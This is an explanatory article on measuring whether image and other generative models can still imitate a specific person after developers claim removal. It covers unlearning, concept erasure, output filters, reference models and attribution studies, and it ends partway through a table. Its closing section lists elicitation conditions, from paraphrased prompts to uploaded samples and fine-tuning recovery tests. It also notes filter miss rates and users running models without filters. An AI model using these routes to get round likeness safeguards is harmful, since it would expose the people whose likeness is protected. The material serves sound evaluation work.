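# Measuring whether a generative model can still imitate a specific person after removal

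## What removal methods do and what they claim

A generative model is a computer program that produces new images, sound or text after training on a large collection of existing examples. Many can imitate a particular person's face or voice, or imitate an artist's or author's style well enough that others would take the result for that person's work. Some of these people object, and some have a legal right to. Article 17 of the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), for example, lets individuals demand, with exceptions, that companies erase their personal data. Developers respond by deleting data, retraining or editing the model, or filtering its inputs and outputs, and they tend to use the same few words, such as "removal" and "unlearning", for all of these methods. Anyone testing whether a model can still imitate a person must first find out which method the developer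 used, because the methods change different parts of the system and support different claims.

### Why there is no record to delete

What a model keeps from its training is its parameters, a very long list of numbers that determine which output it gives for which input. Image generators of the diffusion type, such as the openly released Stable Diffusion, show how those numbers come about. Mansi, Marzari and Leofante (2026), in *Certifying Concept Unlearning in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, set out the procedure. The training software takes a captioned image, adds random noise to it, and has the network predict the noise. It then adjusts the parameters so as to shrink the average error

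$$\mathbb{E}\big[\lVert \varepsilon - \varepsilon_\theta(z_t, x, t)\rVert^2\big],$$

where $\varepsilon$ is the noise that the software added, $z_t$ is the image (in compressed form) after $t$ steps of noising, $x$ is the caption turned into numbers, and $\varepsilon_\theta$ is the prediction that the network makes with parameters $\theta$. To generate a picture, the program starts from pure noise and takes the predicted noise away bit by bit, with the user's prompt in the caption's place. Language models learn in a comparable way, by predicting the next word of a text.

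During training, one photograph of a singer changes a great many parameters by tiny amounts, and thousands of other photographs change the same ones. No step stores the photograph under the singer's name. Bourtoule, Chandrasekaran and colleagues (2019) point out in *Machine Unlearning* that each training update starts from the result of all earlier updates, so the photograph's effect spreads into every later change. They know of no efficient way to calculate what one example contributed. Without that calculation, a developer can remove the contribution only by going back to a copy of the parameters saved before the model trained on the example.

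One GDPR complaint concerned a man who wanted OpenAI to correct ChatGPT's data about him. The Decoder reported that OpenAI said it could not do so without compromising the chatbot's ability to filter out all information about him. OpenAI could block requests that contained his name, but it could not edit his entry because there was none.

*Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* (Bogen, Cooper and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes observed information from latent information. Observed information is whatever the model received in training, such as a sentence giving Susan's phone number. Latent information is what a user can get out of the model although no training example contains it. For example, if one text places Susan in Philadelphia and another says Carlos is going to her house on Thursday, the model may output that Carlos will be in Philadelphia on Thursday. A singer's recordings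 are observed information, while what the model has learned from hundreds of other singers about voices of her age, accent and range is latent. Deleting her recordings does not remove that latent information.

### The methods, from retraining to filters

Retraining is the most thorough option. The developer takes the person's data out of the training set and trains a new model from scratch. Data that was never used in training cannot have influenced the new model, but this guarantee covers only the data that the developer found and removed. Bogen and colleagues ask whether a request to delete someone's images should cover family photographs, or pictures in which the person appears in the background. The software that searches billions of images for one face also makes mistakes.

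The other obstacle is the processor time required. In *Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models*, Gandikota, Materzyńska and colleagues (2023) cite 150,000 hours for Stable Diffusion 2.0, whose developers had filtered explicit images out of the training data. They also ran 4,703 prompts from a test set of inappropriate requests. The older version 1.4 produced 796 images with exposed body parts, and version 2.0 still produced 417. The counts do not show how many of the 417 resulted from images that the filter missed and how many from generalization from images that it rightly kept.

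Structural removal gives the same guarantee as full retraining with less computation, because it retrains only the part of a system that was trained on the data to be removed. In SISA, a scheme by Bourtoule and colleagues, the developer divides the training data into separate shards, trains one model on each, and combines their predictions, for example by majority vote. Each model receives its shard in slices, and the developer saves its parameters before adding each slice. To delete data, the developer finds the shard that contains it, returns to the last state saved before the model saw it, and retrains from there without it. With 20 shards of 50 slices each, this was 4.63 times as fast as full retraining on a set of shopping records and 2.45 times as fast on photographs of house numbers, with a loss of less than two percentage points of accuracy. On ImageNet, a much harder set of object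 photographs, it was only 1.36 times as fast, and accuracy dropped by 19.45 points. Starting from an already trained model reduced that loss considerably.

These models were classifiers, and the removal requests concerned single data points. A famous singer's photographs would probably be in every shard, so every shard would need retraining. Developers also cannot apply the scheme afterwards to a model that was not built for it, which rules out most existing generative models. *IDSISA* (2026), a recent variant, calls parameters "causally exact" if the computation that produced them never used a deleted sample or anything influenced by one. It treats whether the result is statistically indistinguishable from a fully retrained model as a separate question.

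Approximate unlearning starts from the finished model and alters its parameters directly. Some of these methods come with a certificate. Zhang, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, a review whose title abbreviates "systematization of knowledge", give the usual definition. For any set $S$ of possible parameter values,

$$\Pr[\text{edited} \in S] \le e^{\epsilon}\,\Pr[\text{retrained} \in S] + \zeta,$$

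and the same with the two models exchanged. Small $\epsilon$ and $\zeta$ mean that the edited model is nearly as likely as a retrained one to end up with any given parameters, and at zero the two are equivalent. So the certificate can promise at most what retraining would have delivered. As Mansi and colleagues put it, certified unlearning is a guarantee about data removal and leaves open whether someone can still draw the content out of the model.

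Certificates are also hard to get without a lot of computation. *Sequential Subspace Noise Injection Prevents Accuracy Collapse in Certified Unlearning* (2026) argues this for certificates that are based on extra training with added noise and must hold for any starting model. If such a procedure reliably produces a good model in $T$ steps, it must also do so from random parameters. But training a good model from random parameters without the deleted data is retraining, so $T$ cannot be smaller than the number of steps retraining takes. (The definition of certified unlearning does not require a guarantee for every starting model, so a method can avoid this limit by offering a weaker guarantee.) Most unlearning papers, 98 of 132 by Zhang and colleagues' count, offer no formal guarantee. Their methods raise the model's error on the unwanted data (gradient ascent), continue training on the rest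 in the hope that the unwanted part fades, or change selected weights, and the evidence that they worked is a test score.

Concept erasure needs no data from the person at all. It edits an image model so that it stops depicting something the developer names: an object, a style, a celebrity. Gandikota and colleagues keep a frozen copy of the original model and have it predict the noise in a half-finished image twice, once with the name as the prompt (call this prediction $n_{\text{name}}$) and once with no prompt ($n_{\text{blank}}$). The difference between the predictions is the direction in which the name pulls the picture. They then train the edited copy so that its own prediction for the name moves the opposite way, to

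$$n_{\text{blank}} - \eta\,(n_{\text{name}} - n_{\text{blank}}),$$

with $\eta$ setting the strength. What this does depends on which parameters the training may change. If it changes only the cross-attention layers, through which the prompt's text enters the network, Van Gogh's style disappears mainly when the prompt contains his name. If it changes the other layers, aspects of his style also vanish from pictures in the manner of other artists.

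Gandikota and colleagues presented their method as permanent removal that is safe even when users have the model's parameters. Later, *VisualErase* (2026) described many erasure methods as redirecting prompts about the target towards other concepts, and Mansi and colleagues stated that no current method guarantees that the model can no longer generate the concept. *When Are Concepts Erased From Diffusion Models?* (Lu, Kriplani and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes two mechanisms. An edit may steer the model away from a concept it can still draw, or it may destroy the model's ability to draw that concept. Testers often count the removal of "dog" as successful when a prompt for a dog yields a clean picture of something else. But diffusion models also produce clean pictures from nonsense strings, so this result is equally consistent with both mechanisms.

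Filters do not change the generative model. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.0 System Card* (2026), the safety document for an image generator, describes three checks: one on the user's request before generation, one on any text and images passed to the generator, and one on the finished picture. In a test with prompts designed to break the company's rules, the generator made 3,112 images, of which 685 violated policy. The filters caught 658 of these and missed 27, or 3.9%. In "thinking" mode, where the system reasons and searches the web before drawing, they missed 58 of 464 violating images, or 12.5%. For the successor, OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card* gives the share of such prompts that ended in a violating image on the user's screen: 1.09% for one of its two models over all categories, and 1.64% in a mixed category that includes fabricated or compromising depictions of real people.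 None of these figures isolates likenesses, but they show that the assurance a filter offers is a miss rate on a particular set of prompts.

### Removal, suppression and five mismatches

Bogen and colleagues sort these methods by aim. Removal takes a person's data out of training so that it has no influence on the parameters. Suppression makes the model, or the system around it, less likely to output certain content, regardless of what the parameters encode. Retraining and structural removal are removal methods, and certified unlearning approximates removal. Filters and concept erasure are suppression methods. The literature uses "machine unlearning" for both and does not always distinguish them in the same way. *SoK* (2025), a review of unlearning for language models, classifies methods by intention, so it counts gradient ascent as removal even though the method offers no proof that anything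 is gone. For testing, it is more useful to classify methods by what they guarantee than by what they intend.

From this distinction Bogen and colleagues derive five mismatches between what the methods do and what people want from them.

1. Suppressing outputs does not replace removing data. The data may still shape the parameters, and a law that demands their deletion will probably not accept a filter instead.
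2. Removing data does not guarantee suppression. A model that never saw a certain phone number can still produce it, having seen many others, and an image model that trained only on openly licensed pictures can still draw a Mickey Mouse. It is also unclear what to delete. Taking out every copyrighted image of Spiderman leaves photographs of people in Spiderman costumes, while taking out everything red, blue and spidery would wreck the model.
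3. A model is not the same thing as its outputs, because the user contributes too. Someone who types in a man's age and address may get a correct guess about his health from a model that has learned only from people like him.
4. Outputs are not the same thing as their uses. A cloned voice reading a birthday greeting is harmless until somebody plays it to a bank.
5. Removal and suppression both have side effects on material that nobody meant to touch, as with the painters who lost part of their style along with Van Gogh.

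The gap between removing data and preventing outputs matters most for likenesses, since nearly everyone resembles somebody. It is also a problem for how some researchers define success. *TILDE* (George, Murata and colleagues, 2026) takes as its ideal a model trained from scratch without the unwanted data, and describes the target concept as absent from that model. That may be roughly right for a cartoon character, but it may well be false for an illustrator with many imitators. If it is false, an edited model that matched the ideal perfectly would still imitate her.

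### Three claims a developer may make

The word "removed" can express any of three claims. The data claim is that the person's data no longer influence the model. The ability claim is that the model can no longer imitate the person. The output claim is that users will not see imitations.

One of these claims can be true while another is false. Suppose many people copy an illustrator who draws in ink with pale washes. If the developer retrains the model without any of her pictures, the data claim is true. The ability claim is still false if the copyists' work remains in the training set and a prompt describing ink and pale washes produces drawings that her own publisher would accept. If the developer instead edits the old model so heavily that no prompt recovers her style, the ability claim is true, but the data claim is false because her pictures still influence how the model draws other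 things, such as hands. If the developer leaves the model unchanged and adds a filter that happens to catch every imitation, only the output claim is true. A user of the heavily edited model, with no filter in place, might also upload one of her drawings and ask for another like it. If that works, users see imitations even though text prompts alone produce none. An ability claim therefore means little unless it specifies which inputs a tester may use.

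Public statements usually make one of these claims or a weaker one. LinkedIn's opt-out from AI training, as Fortune (2024) quoted it, "does not affect training that has already taken place", and Windows Latest's *LinkedIn AI training on personal data* (2025) found the same reservation a year later. This is a claim about the data used to train future models and does not cover the present one. After users of OpenAI's video app Sora made disrespectful clips of Martin Luther King Jr., Fortune (2025) reported, the company and his estate announced stronger guardrails and said that representatives could ask OpenAI to keep a person's likeness out of the app's "cameos". These measures concern outputs and do not address training data. The same is true of the opt-out list for public figures that OpenAI described in *Thoughts on setting policy for new AI capabilities* and of the refusal to imitate a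 living artist's style, quoted in eWeek's *OpenAI Halts Studio Ghibli-Style Images Trend*.

Each claim needs its own evidence. The data claim can be supported by a mathematical certificate or by documentary evidence, which includes a list of what was in the training set, a search for copies and reposts under other names, and logs that tie the released model to that set. The model's outputs cannot settle the claim, because a resemblance may come from other people's work and a lack of resemblance may come from a filter. The parameters cannot settle it either. Bourtoule and colleagues note that models trained on the same data can have different parameters, and that changing the data does not necessarily change the parameters.

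Testing the ability claim requires elicitation, meaning determined attempts to get the imitation out of the model with the filters switched off. If the question is whether the person's own data are responsible, it also requires comparison with a retrained reference. Failure to find an imitation supports the claim only to the extent that the search was thorough. Testing the output claim requires testing the whole product as users encounter it, including its filters, and the resulting rate holds only for the version and prompts tested. Developers who release a model's parameters can hardly make this claim, because users can run the model without the filter, as they did with the first version of Stable Diffusion.

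### Embeddings and similarity scores

Testing the ability claim or the output claim requires a way to decide whether an output resembles the person. Tests can involve thousands of outputs, too many to judge entirely by eye, so most measurements rely on embeddings. An embedding is a list of numbers, often several hundred, that a neural network uses to represent an image, a recording or a text. The network is trained so that the embeddings of similar items are close together. What counts as similar depends on the training. A face-recognition network places two photographs of the same woman close together even if the lighting differs. CLIP, which is trained on captioned pictures, places a photograph close to a sentence that describes it.

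A similarity score is a number for how alike two items are, usually computed from their embeddings. The commonest is the cosine of the angle between the two lists $a$ and $b$:

$$\cos(a,b) = \frac{a\cdot b}{\lVert a\rVert\,\lVert b\rVert}.$$

The cosine similarity of two vectors is 1 when they point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles. For example, (3, 4) and (4, 3) score 24/25, or 0.96, and (3, 4) and (−4, 3) score 0. George and colleagues use such a score to decide whether a picture shows Pikachu. They embed the picture and several short phrases, such as "a photo of Pikachu", with CLIP, average the cosines between the picture and each phrase, and treat the picture as harmless if the average is no higher than a threshold $\tau$. For a real person, a tester would more often compare the output with genuine photographs or recordings.

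Similarity scores from different networks are not comparable. A cosine similarity of 0.7 may indicate the same man in one face-recognition system and two brothers in another, so each network's threshold has to be set using its scores for pairs of people known to be different. George and colleagues train their edited model to lower its CLIP score, so a low CLIP score afterwards is weaker evidence that the likeness has gone than a low score from a network that was not used in the edit.

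## Establishing what the model would produce without the person's data

Suppose a developer has edited an image model so that it no longer draws like a certain illustrator, and a tester asks the edited model for a hundred drawings in her style. A network that compares styles gives them an average similarity of 0.45 to her published work. The tester cannot tell from this number whether the edit worked. If a model that never trained on her drawings also scores 0.45, the resemblance comes from other people's pictures, and deleting hers could not have lowered it. If that model scores 0.20, the edited one has probably kept something of hers. (These figures are invented.)

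The obvious comparison is a retrained reference, a model trained from scratch on the same data without the illustrator's work. Retraining is expensive, and its results vary. Bogen and colleagues point out that training involves chance, for example in the order of the examples, so two models trained on identical data can produce quite different pictures for the same prompt. A tester with a single reference cannot know whether a gap of 0.05 comes from the illustrator's data or from chance. Several references, trained in different random orders, would show how large a gap chance alone produces.

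A leave-one-out ensemble takes less compute than retraining the model without the artist's work. It consists of separately trained parts, and the tester switches off those that trained on her work. A third option is a model trained on a restricted corpus, such as photographs only. This model never trained on her drawings, but it also lacks much other material. If it fails to imitate her, the reason may be that it never trained on any ink drawings.

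### Removing one contributor at a time

The largest leave-one-out experiment appeared in *Nature Communications* in August 2026. Dai and Gifford (2026), in *Outputs of generative diffusion models are often unattributable*, asked how much a generated picture depends on any one contributor to the training data. They generate a picture $y$ with the full model. For each unit $i$ of the training data, they then generate it again with a model that lacks that unit, keeping the prompt and the random starting noise the same, and obtain $y_i$. The counterfactual radius of the picture is the largest change that any single removal causes:

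$$\mathrm{CR}(y) = \max_i \, d(y, y_i).$$

The distance $d$ is the difference between either pixels or embeddings from OpenCLIP, an open version of CLIP. If removing one artist changes the picture by 9 and removing any other changes it by at most 2, the radius is 9 and the picture depends on that artist. If no removal changes it by more than 2, the picture does not depend on any particular artist.

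With ordinary training, this would take a new model for every unit. Dai and Gifford avoid the expense by distributing the units over the components of an ensemble according to a code. A toy case with six units and four components shows the principle:

| Unit | Component 1 | Component 2 | Component 3 | Component 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | yes | yes | | |
| B | yes | | yes | |
| C | yes | | | yes |
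| D | | yes | yes | |
| E | | yes | | yes |
| F | | | yes | yes |

Each component is a diffusion model trained on three of the units, and the ensemble averages the components' predictions. To remove A, the tester switches off components 1 and 2. The other two never trained on A, but together they trained on B, C, D, E and F. This works for every unit because no two units share the same pair of components. The ensemble takes four training runs, while training one full model and a separate model for each of the six removals would take seven.

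The saving grows quickly with the number of components. With 22 components and each unit assigned to 11 of them, there are 705,432 possible combinations. *Ablation Based Counterfactuals* (Dai and Gifford, 2024), an earlier version of the work, used 22 or 24 components in its main ensembles, with each component trained on about half the data.

For the 2026 study they trained 24 ensembles on between 256 and 162,770 images from seven public collections, which include handwritten digits (MNIST), photographs of celebrities (CelebA) and artworks (ArtBench). In 16 ensembles a unit was one image. In six it was every picture of one person, and in two it was every work by one artist. Dai and Gifford generated 25 to 100 pictures from each ensemble and found that the mean radius shrinks as the training set grows, roughly by an inverse power law,

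$$\overline{\mathrm{CR}} \approx c\,N^{-k},$$

where $N$ is the number of training images and $c$ and $k$ are fitted constants. Every tenfold increase in $N$ therefore divides the radius by the same factor. The fit is good for pixel differences ($R^2 = 0.85$) and looser for embeddings ($R^2 = 0.59$), where about two fifths of the variation has some other source than the size of the training set. They call the trend attribution decay.

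The radius also fell when the units were people or artists. The evidence for artists is weaker than its p-value (below $10^{-22}$) suggests, because it comes from only two ensembles. One was trained on 1,336 works and the other on 50,000 works from a different collection, and the ensemble trained on fewer works produced noticeably blurrier pictures. Some of the difference in radius may come from the collections or the blur.

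The ensemble design could produce the decay. Removing a unit switches off about half the components, and this may change the output less when the components have trained on more data and agree more closely. To check this, Dai and Gifford trained 1,282 ordinary diffusion models on digits. One trained on a set of 256 images, one trained on a set of 1,024, and each of the others trained on one of these sets with a single image left out. The radius was again smaller for the larger set. The decay therefore also occurs without an ensemble when single images of digits are removed, and a further run found the same for small pictures of clothing, but Dai and Gifford did not retrain models with a person or an artist left out.

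One image is a smaller share of 8,192 than of 256, so they also divided the digits into 96 units to make each removal take the same share of the data. The radius still fell as the dataset grew. It also fell in models that accept text prompts. Among 3,731 digits drawn in pure black and white, 14 had a radius of exactly zero because the picture came out identical whichever unit was missing.

### How often the nearest match is wrong

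The same ensembles allowed a test of the most natural way to trace an output, which is to find the training image it most resembles. If that image (or its maker) was responsible, leaving it out of training should change the output enough that the image is no longer the closest match. If the image is still the closest match, the attribution was wrong.

Dai and Gifford correct for attributions that change for unrelated reasons. Let $p_1$ be the share of attributions that stay the same after removal of the supposedly responsible unit, and $p_2$ the share that stay the same after removal of a random other unit. The false attribution rate is $p_1/p_2$. If 45 of 100 attributions stay the same after the first kind of removal and 90 of 100 after the second, the rate is 0.5, meaning about half the attributions were wrong.

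The rate rose with the size of the training set, almost without interruption in two series of 62 ensembles trained on digits and on clothing. For example, the ensemble trained on 1,336 artworks produced a picture whose closest match was *Man in Prayer*, a fifteenth-century painting by Robert Campin or Rogier van der Weyden. Without Campin's works, the picture was significantly different. The ensemble trained on 50,000 artworks produced a picture whose closest match was a view of Castel Gandolfo by the eighteenth-century painter Thomas Jones. Without Jones's works, the picture was nearly the same.

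In a removal test, a high similarity score between an output and the illustrator's drawings is therefore weak evidence that her drawings caused the output, and this evidence becomes weaker as the training set gets larger.

### What a small radius leaves open

*When AI art has no author* (2026), MIT's announcement of the study, says that one can often remove every image by a given artist "and the generated sample doesn't change". That is accurate for the samples in the study, but readers can easily mistake it for a claim that the model can still paint like the artist without having trained on her work. Kaptur, a trade site for the photography business, objected to press coverage that used the Mona Lisa as an example. The paper never mentions the painting, and a model with no information about it could not reproduce it.

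The ensembles in the study generated most of their faces and paintings from random noise, not from requests to imitate a particular person. A landscape may stay the same when Thomas Jones's paintings are removed from the training data because many other painters in the collection also painted hills. This does not show that the full model could produce a Jones on request, or that the reduced model still could. A tester would have to ask both models for a Jones and compare the results with his paintings. Some ensembles did take text prompts, but for those too Dai and Gifford measured how much a picture changed, not whom it resembled.

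An experiment in the 2024 version comes closer. Dai and Gifford removed whole classes of images, such as all pictures of one digit or one type of garment, and used a classifier to count how often the model still produced that class. The count generally fell in both the ensembles and the retrained models. The exception was pullovers, which seemed to become more frequent after retraining without them. They write that the classifier probably confused pullovers with shirts and dresses, which look alike at 28 by 28 pixels. A face or style network that confuses similar faces or styles could likewise lead to the false conclusion that a model can still imitate a person after removal.

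The units were also small. In the 2024 version, the largest CelebA ensemble had 162,770 photographs of 8,192 celebrities, or about 20 each, and the ArtBench ensemble had about 24 works per artist. Commercial models have thousands of captioned pictures of famous people in their training data. They train on up to about a billion images, several thousand times as many as the largest ensemble. If the power law continues that far, a typical contributor's effect on a typical picture is tiny. But Dai and Gifford note that even models of that size have produced near copies of training images at a rate of around one in a million, and such copies do depend on particular data.

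Removal in the study was also cleaner than in commercial practice. Kaptur observes that switching off components removes one file, whereas a well-known work survives in a scraped collection as reproductions, crops and descriptions. Even so, removal in the study may not have been quite complete. In the 2024 version, the art ensembles relied on Stable Diffusion's autoencoder, which compresses and restores pictures, and its training data may have overlapped with the images under test. Dai and Gifford trained their own autoencoder on separate photographs for some of the celebrity ensembles to exclude this possibility.

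They offer a conjecture about the cause of the decay. The features that matter to a model may be spread over the training set many times, so that any one contributor's share is also available from others. If so, removing near-duplicates from the data, which usually reduces copying, might make outputs easier to trace, and the decay should occur in other kinds of model too, since redundancy belongs to the data. Neither prediction has a test in the paper. The conjecture fits the case of the illustrator whose copyists remain in the training set. (Dai and Gifford also suggest that untraceable outputs could rebut a claim that the developer had access to a work, which is a matter for copyright courts.)

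### Models asked for a particular likeness

CommonCanvas, an openly licensed model, can draw Mickey Mouse because it trained on pictures of him, though not on Disney's. *Between Randomness and Arbitrariness* (2024) recounts that its developers gathered roughly 70 million images with Creative Commons licences and used software to write the captions. Bogen and colleagues trace the mouse to holiday photographs that people had taken at places like Disney World and published under open licences. The case shows what happens when a developer defines the deletion by who owns a picture and not by what is in it. It does not show that a model can produce Mickey Mouse from pictures of other cartoon mice.

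How many pictures a model needs before it can imitate someone by name is the subject of a study in *Transactions on Machine Learning Research*. The ideal experiment would train many models, each with a different number of pictures of the same person. Because of the cost, Verma, Rassin and colleagues (2025), in *How Many Images Does It Take?*, compared different people within one existing model. They took 400 celebrities, 400 politicians, 400 classical artists and 400 modern ones, from names with no pictures in the training data to names with hundreds of thousands. For each they

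1. searched the training captions for the name and used a face or style network to keep only the pictures that really showed the person or the style (about 60% did);
2. generated 1,000 images from five prompts, such as "A painting in the style of X";
3. scored these by their average similarity to the ten closest training pictures; and
4. sorted the names by number of pictures and had an algorithm find the point at which the scores jump.

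They call that point the imitation threshold. It lay between 208 and 626 pictures:

| Model (training data) | Celebrities | Politicians | Classical artists | Modern artists |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LDM (LAION-400M) | 626 | 449 | 416 | 412 |
| Stable Diffusion 1.1 (LAION-2B) | 399 | 284 | 304 | 208 |
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 (LAION-2B) | 371 | 302 | 302 | 212 |
| Stable Diffusion 2.1 (LAION-5B) | 617 | 385 | 330 | 292 |

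The threshold estimates are less exact than they look. For Stable Diffusion 1.1, Verma and colleagues give the celebrity threshold once as 399 ± 3 and once as 399 ± 85. The smaller margin is the standard error of an average over 1,000 resamples of the names. The larger one appears to be the spread between resamples, which better indicates how much the result might change with another list of celebrities.

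People broadly agreed with the automatic scores. Fifteen participants rated generated pictures of 40 celebrities, and their ratings had a rank correlation of 0.85 with those scores. When Verma and colleagues counted a rating of 3 or more out of 5 as a successful imitation, their threshold classified 82.5% of the celebrities correctly. For artistic styles, they relied on a single art expert, who agreed with the threshold on 19 of 20 artists.

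They also tried the direct experiment on a small scale. They took ten politicians who became known only after Stable Diffusion 1.4 came out, mixed between 50 and 800 pictures of them with 10,000 other images, and trained the model a little further. At 250 pictures, the average score reached 0.26, the typical score for politicians above the threshold. The original method had put that model's threshold at 234. The two figures are close, but the scores climbed gradually, from 0.07 with 50 pictures to 0.16 with 100, 0.21 with 200 and 0.29 with 400. There was no jump at 250, and a tester who required a closer or looser likeness would get a different threshold.

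Names with no pictures in the training data are the most informative for measuring removal. In Stable Diffusion 1.1, unseen celebrities had face scores close to 0, so the model could not produce their faces from their names. Unseen artists scored about 0.2. Verma and colleagues attribute this to the style network, which separates artists less sharply than the face network separates faces. Real resemblance between artists would have the same effect, and the study cannot separate the two explanations because it assumes that other people in the training data do not affect a person's score. That assumption leaves out the effect of copyists on the score of an illustrator who has many of them. Every prompt also contained a name, so a low score is only weak evidence that users could not get an imitation by describing the face or style in other words.

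In *Opt-In Art*, Ren, Materzyńska and colleagues (2024) excluded nearly all art from the training data, rather than one artist's work. From a collection of photographs, they discarded those whose captions mentioned art or whose CLIP embeddings were close to art terms. In a sample of 10,000 of the remaining 9.11 million, they found about 70 containing some art, mostly sculptures, logos and installations, and no paintings. They trained the whole image model, including the autoencoder, on these photographs and used a text encoder trained only on text. They then trained a small add-on to the model for each of 17 painters with distinct styles, using 9 to 50 paintings per painter.

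With the add-on, the photograph-trained model scored 0.34 on style similarity. Stable Diffusion 1.4, which had trained on a great deal of art but received only the painter's name, scored 0.22, and viewers preferred the photograph-trained model's style 76.2% of the time. But when Stable Diffusion received example pictures through another method, it scored 0.47, and viewers chose the photograph-trained model only 31.5% of the time. Viewers judged the photograph-trained model's pictures to be closer to the artist's work than a real painting only 17.5% of the time.

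So a model can learn a style quickly even if it was never trained on paintings. This doesn't show imitation without data, because the add-on was trained on the painter's own works. But it does mean that even a reference model perfectly retrained without the illustrator's work may need only a few dozen of the illustrator's pictures to imitate the style, and anyone who has those pictures can supply them.

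Leave-one-style-out models allow a more direct look at what one style contributes. Murata, Takida and colleagues (2026), in *GUDA*, trained Stable Diffusion 1.5 further on pictures in 60 styles. For each of 16 styles they then repeated this from the same starting point with only the other 59. To find out how much style $k$ contributed to a given picture, they compute

$$\text{score}_k = \mathrm{ELBO}_{\text{all 60}} - \mathrm{ELBO}_{\text{without } k},$$

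where the ELBO (evidence lower bound) is a computable lower limit on the log-probability that a model assigns to the picture. The style whose absence costs the most probability counts as the main contributor.

They tested whether unlearned models, which are faster to produce, could replace these references. The unlearned models matched the references on the main style for 45.6% of 320 pictures, compared with 33.8% for plain CLIP similarity and about 6% for guessing. On ten classes of small photographs, with references trained from scratch, agreement was 72.7%. For the styles, unlearning took about 9 hours instead of 46, but the unlearned models disagreed with the references on more than half the pictures, which makes them a poor basis for a verdict about one person.

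The reference models are limited because they all started from Stable Diffusion 1.5, whose original training data included art. A style left out of the further training may still have been in that earlier data. The score measures how probable a finished picture is under each model, not whether the model trained without a style can produce that style when a user asks for it.

### Deciding what counts as the person's data

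All these comparisons require deciding what counts as the illustrator's data. Her own drawings are easy to classify, but the training set may also contain reposts under other names, photographs of her book covers, fan art, and tutorials that describe how she lays a wash. The same question arises for recordings of a singer's tribute acts and impersonators, and for images of an actor's lookalikes.

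Even the obvious items are hard to find. Verma and colleagues counted 172 pictures of the actress Thandiwe Newton, which was below their threshold for imitation, yet the model imitated her fairly well. They had searched for only one spelling of her first name, and there were 12,177 more pictures under "Thandie Newton". A developer who deleted only the 172 would have a reference model that could still produce her likeness.

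Many pictures of a person don't have that person's name in the caption. Verma and colleagues ran a face recognition network over 100,000 random training images and found 120 matches for ten very famous people, only 6 of which had the person's name in the caption. They consider the omission small because the other 114 pictures are few among 100,000. But deletion depends on finding a large share of a person's own pictures, and a caption search would have missed 95% of these matches. Some of the matches must be mistakes, because the network reported 52 pictures of Abraham Lincoln. At that rate, the full collection of 2.3 billion images would contain more than a million pictures of him, whereas the caption search had found about 71,000.

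For these reasons, Bogen and colleagues warn against a tempting argument in copyright cases: that the plaintiff's work did not matter because a model retrained without it produces the same output. It is remarkably hard to be sure that the retrained model had no copy or derivative of the work. The developer's documents may not be enough to establish this either. *Risk-Aware Output Control Should be the Focus of Machine Unlearning* (Alkhatib, Xiao and Tay, 2026) cites earlier research in which a model owner could construct a training log that omits certain data, even though training on those data could have produced the same parameters.

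One solution is to train several reference models, deleting more data each time. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that 60 of 100 drawings from the original model pass for the illustrator's work. The count falls to 45 for a reference trained without her drawings and their copies, and to 10 for one trained without fan art and known copyists' work as well. Her own pictures then account for 15 of the 60, and most of the rest depend on work by people who draw like her. If an edited model scores 44, the edit has reduced imitation about as much as deleting her data would. But the edited model and the first reference can both still imitate her, so it would be false to claim that either has lost that ability.

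The wider deletion makes the results harder to interpret. It may remove thousands of ink drawings, and the second reference may then imitate her less well partly because it is worse at ink drawing in general. A tester can check this by asking both references for ink drawings in no particular artist's style. Descriptions are even harder to remove, since phrases such as "pale washes" also appear in captions unrelated to her.

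### Measures that miss a difference from the reference

An edited model can match the reference on one measure and differ on another. Many unlearning methods aim to bring the edited model's parameters close to those of a retrained one, but Alkhatib and colleagues argue that similar parameters are weak evidence of similar behaviour. Suppose a model with parameters $a$ and $b$ outputs $a \cdot b \cdot x$ for an input $x$. If $a \cdot x$ is 10,000, changing $b$ by only 0.001 changes the output by 10. When Alkhatib and colleagues slightly disturbed the first layer of five trained image classifiers, the classifiers lost accuracy and changed some of their answers. Large networks can also have very different parameters and give the same outputs.

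They extend the criticism to certified unlearning. For an image that a classifier was supposed to have forgotten, they map the regions that drive its decision, and the map from a model treated with a certified method visibly differs from that of a retrained model. This is weaker evidence than the disturbed classifiers, because it concerns one image and two retrained models might differ as much from each other. A certificate of the kind defined earlier also guarantees more than nearby parameters. It holds for any set of parameter values, including the set of all values that make the model produce a certain output, so with small $\epsilon$ and $\zeta$ it limits behaviour too. With a large $\epsilon$ it limits very little. At $\epsilon = 5$, the edited model may be almost 150 times as likely as a retrained one to show the behaviour in question.

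Their broader proposal is to certify how often a model produces unwanted outputs instead of trying to match the retrained reference. They would prefer a model that trained on someone's data and provably does not reveal it to one that never had the data but might reveal the same facts. This is sensible for the output claim, but it does not address the data claim, and a tester cannot use it to determine whether an imitation comes from the person's own pictures or from her copyists'.

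Summary scores of outputs can also mislead. In the style experiment by Murata and colleagues, one older method's ranking of all 16 styles matched the references slightly better than CLIP similarity's did (a correlation of 0.147 against 0.117). Yet it named the right main style for only 4.7% of the pictures, which is worse than guessing. Its correlation came from styles further down the list that hardly mattered. An average similarity score can fail in the same way. Suppose the edited model and the reference both average 0.30 over a hundred drawings, but five of the edited model's drawings score above 0.80 and none of the reference's do. The edited model can still imitate the illustrator, even though the two averages are equal.

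## Trying to produce the imitation

If an edited image model produces a stranger's face for the prompt "a portrait of Brad Pitt", that is weak evidence that it can no longer draw him, because the developer may have trained the edit on almost exactly those words. Other users will describe the actor without naming him, upload a photograph of him, or train the model further for their own purposes, and any of these can bring his face back. How hard a tester should try depends on the claim being tested, including which of these users it covers.

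The conditions below are ordered from least to most effort. The last is a recovery test, which trains the model a little more and measures how much of the removed ability returns.

| Condition | Who would do this | What a successful imitation contradicts |
|---|---|---|
| The person's name | A casual user | The output claim if the filters are on, the ability claim if they are off |
| A paraphrase or description | A user who avoids the name or doesn't know it | The same claims, for a wider range of prompts |
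| A sample of the person | Anyone with a photograph, recording or drawing | The output claim for a product that accepts uploads; the ability claim only if it covers such inputs |
| A recovery test | Anyone who has the parameters, including a developer who updates the model | A claim that the ability is gone and not just hidden |

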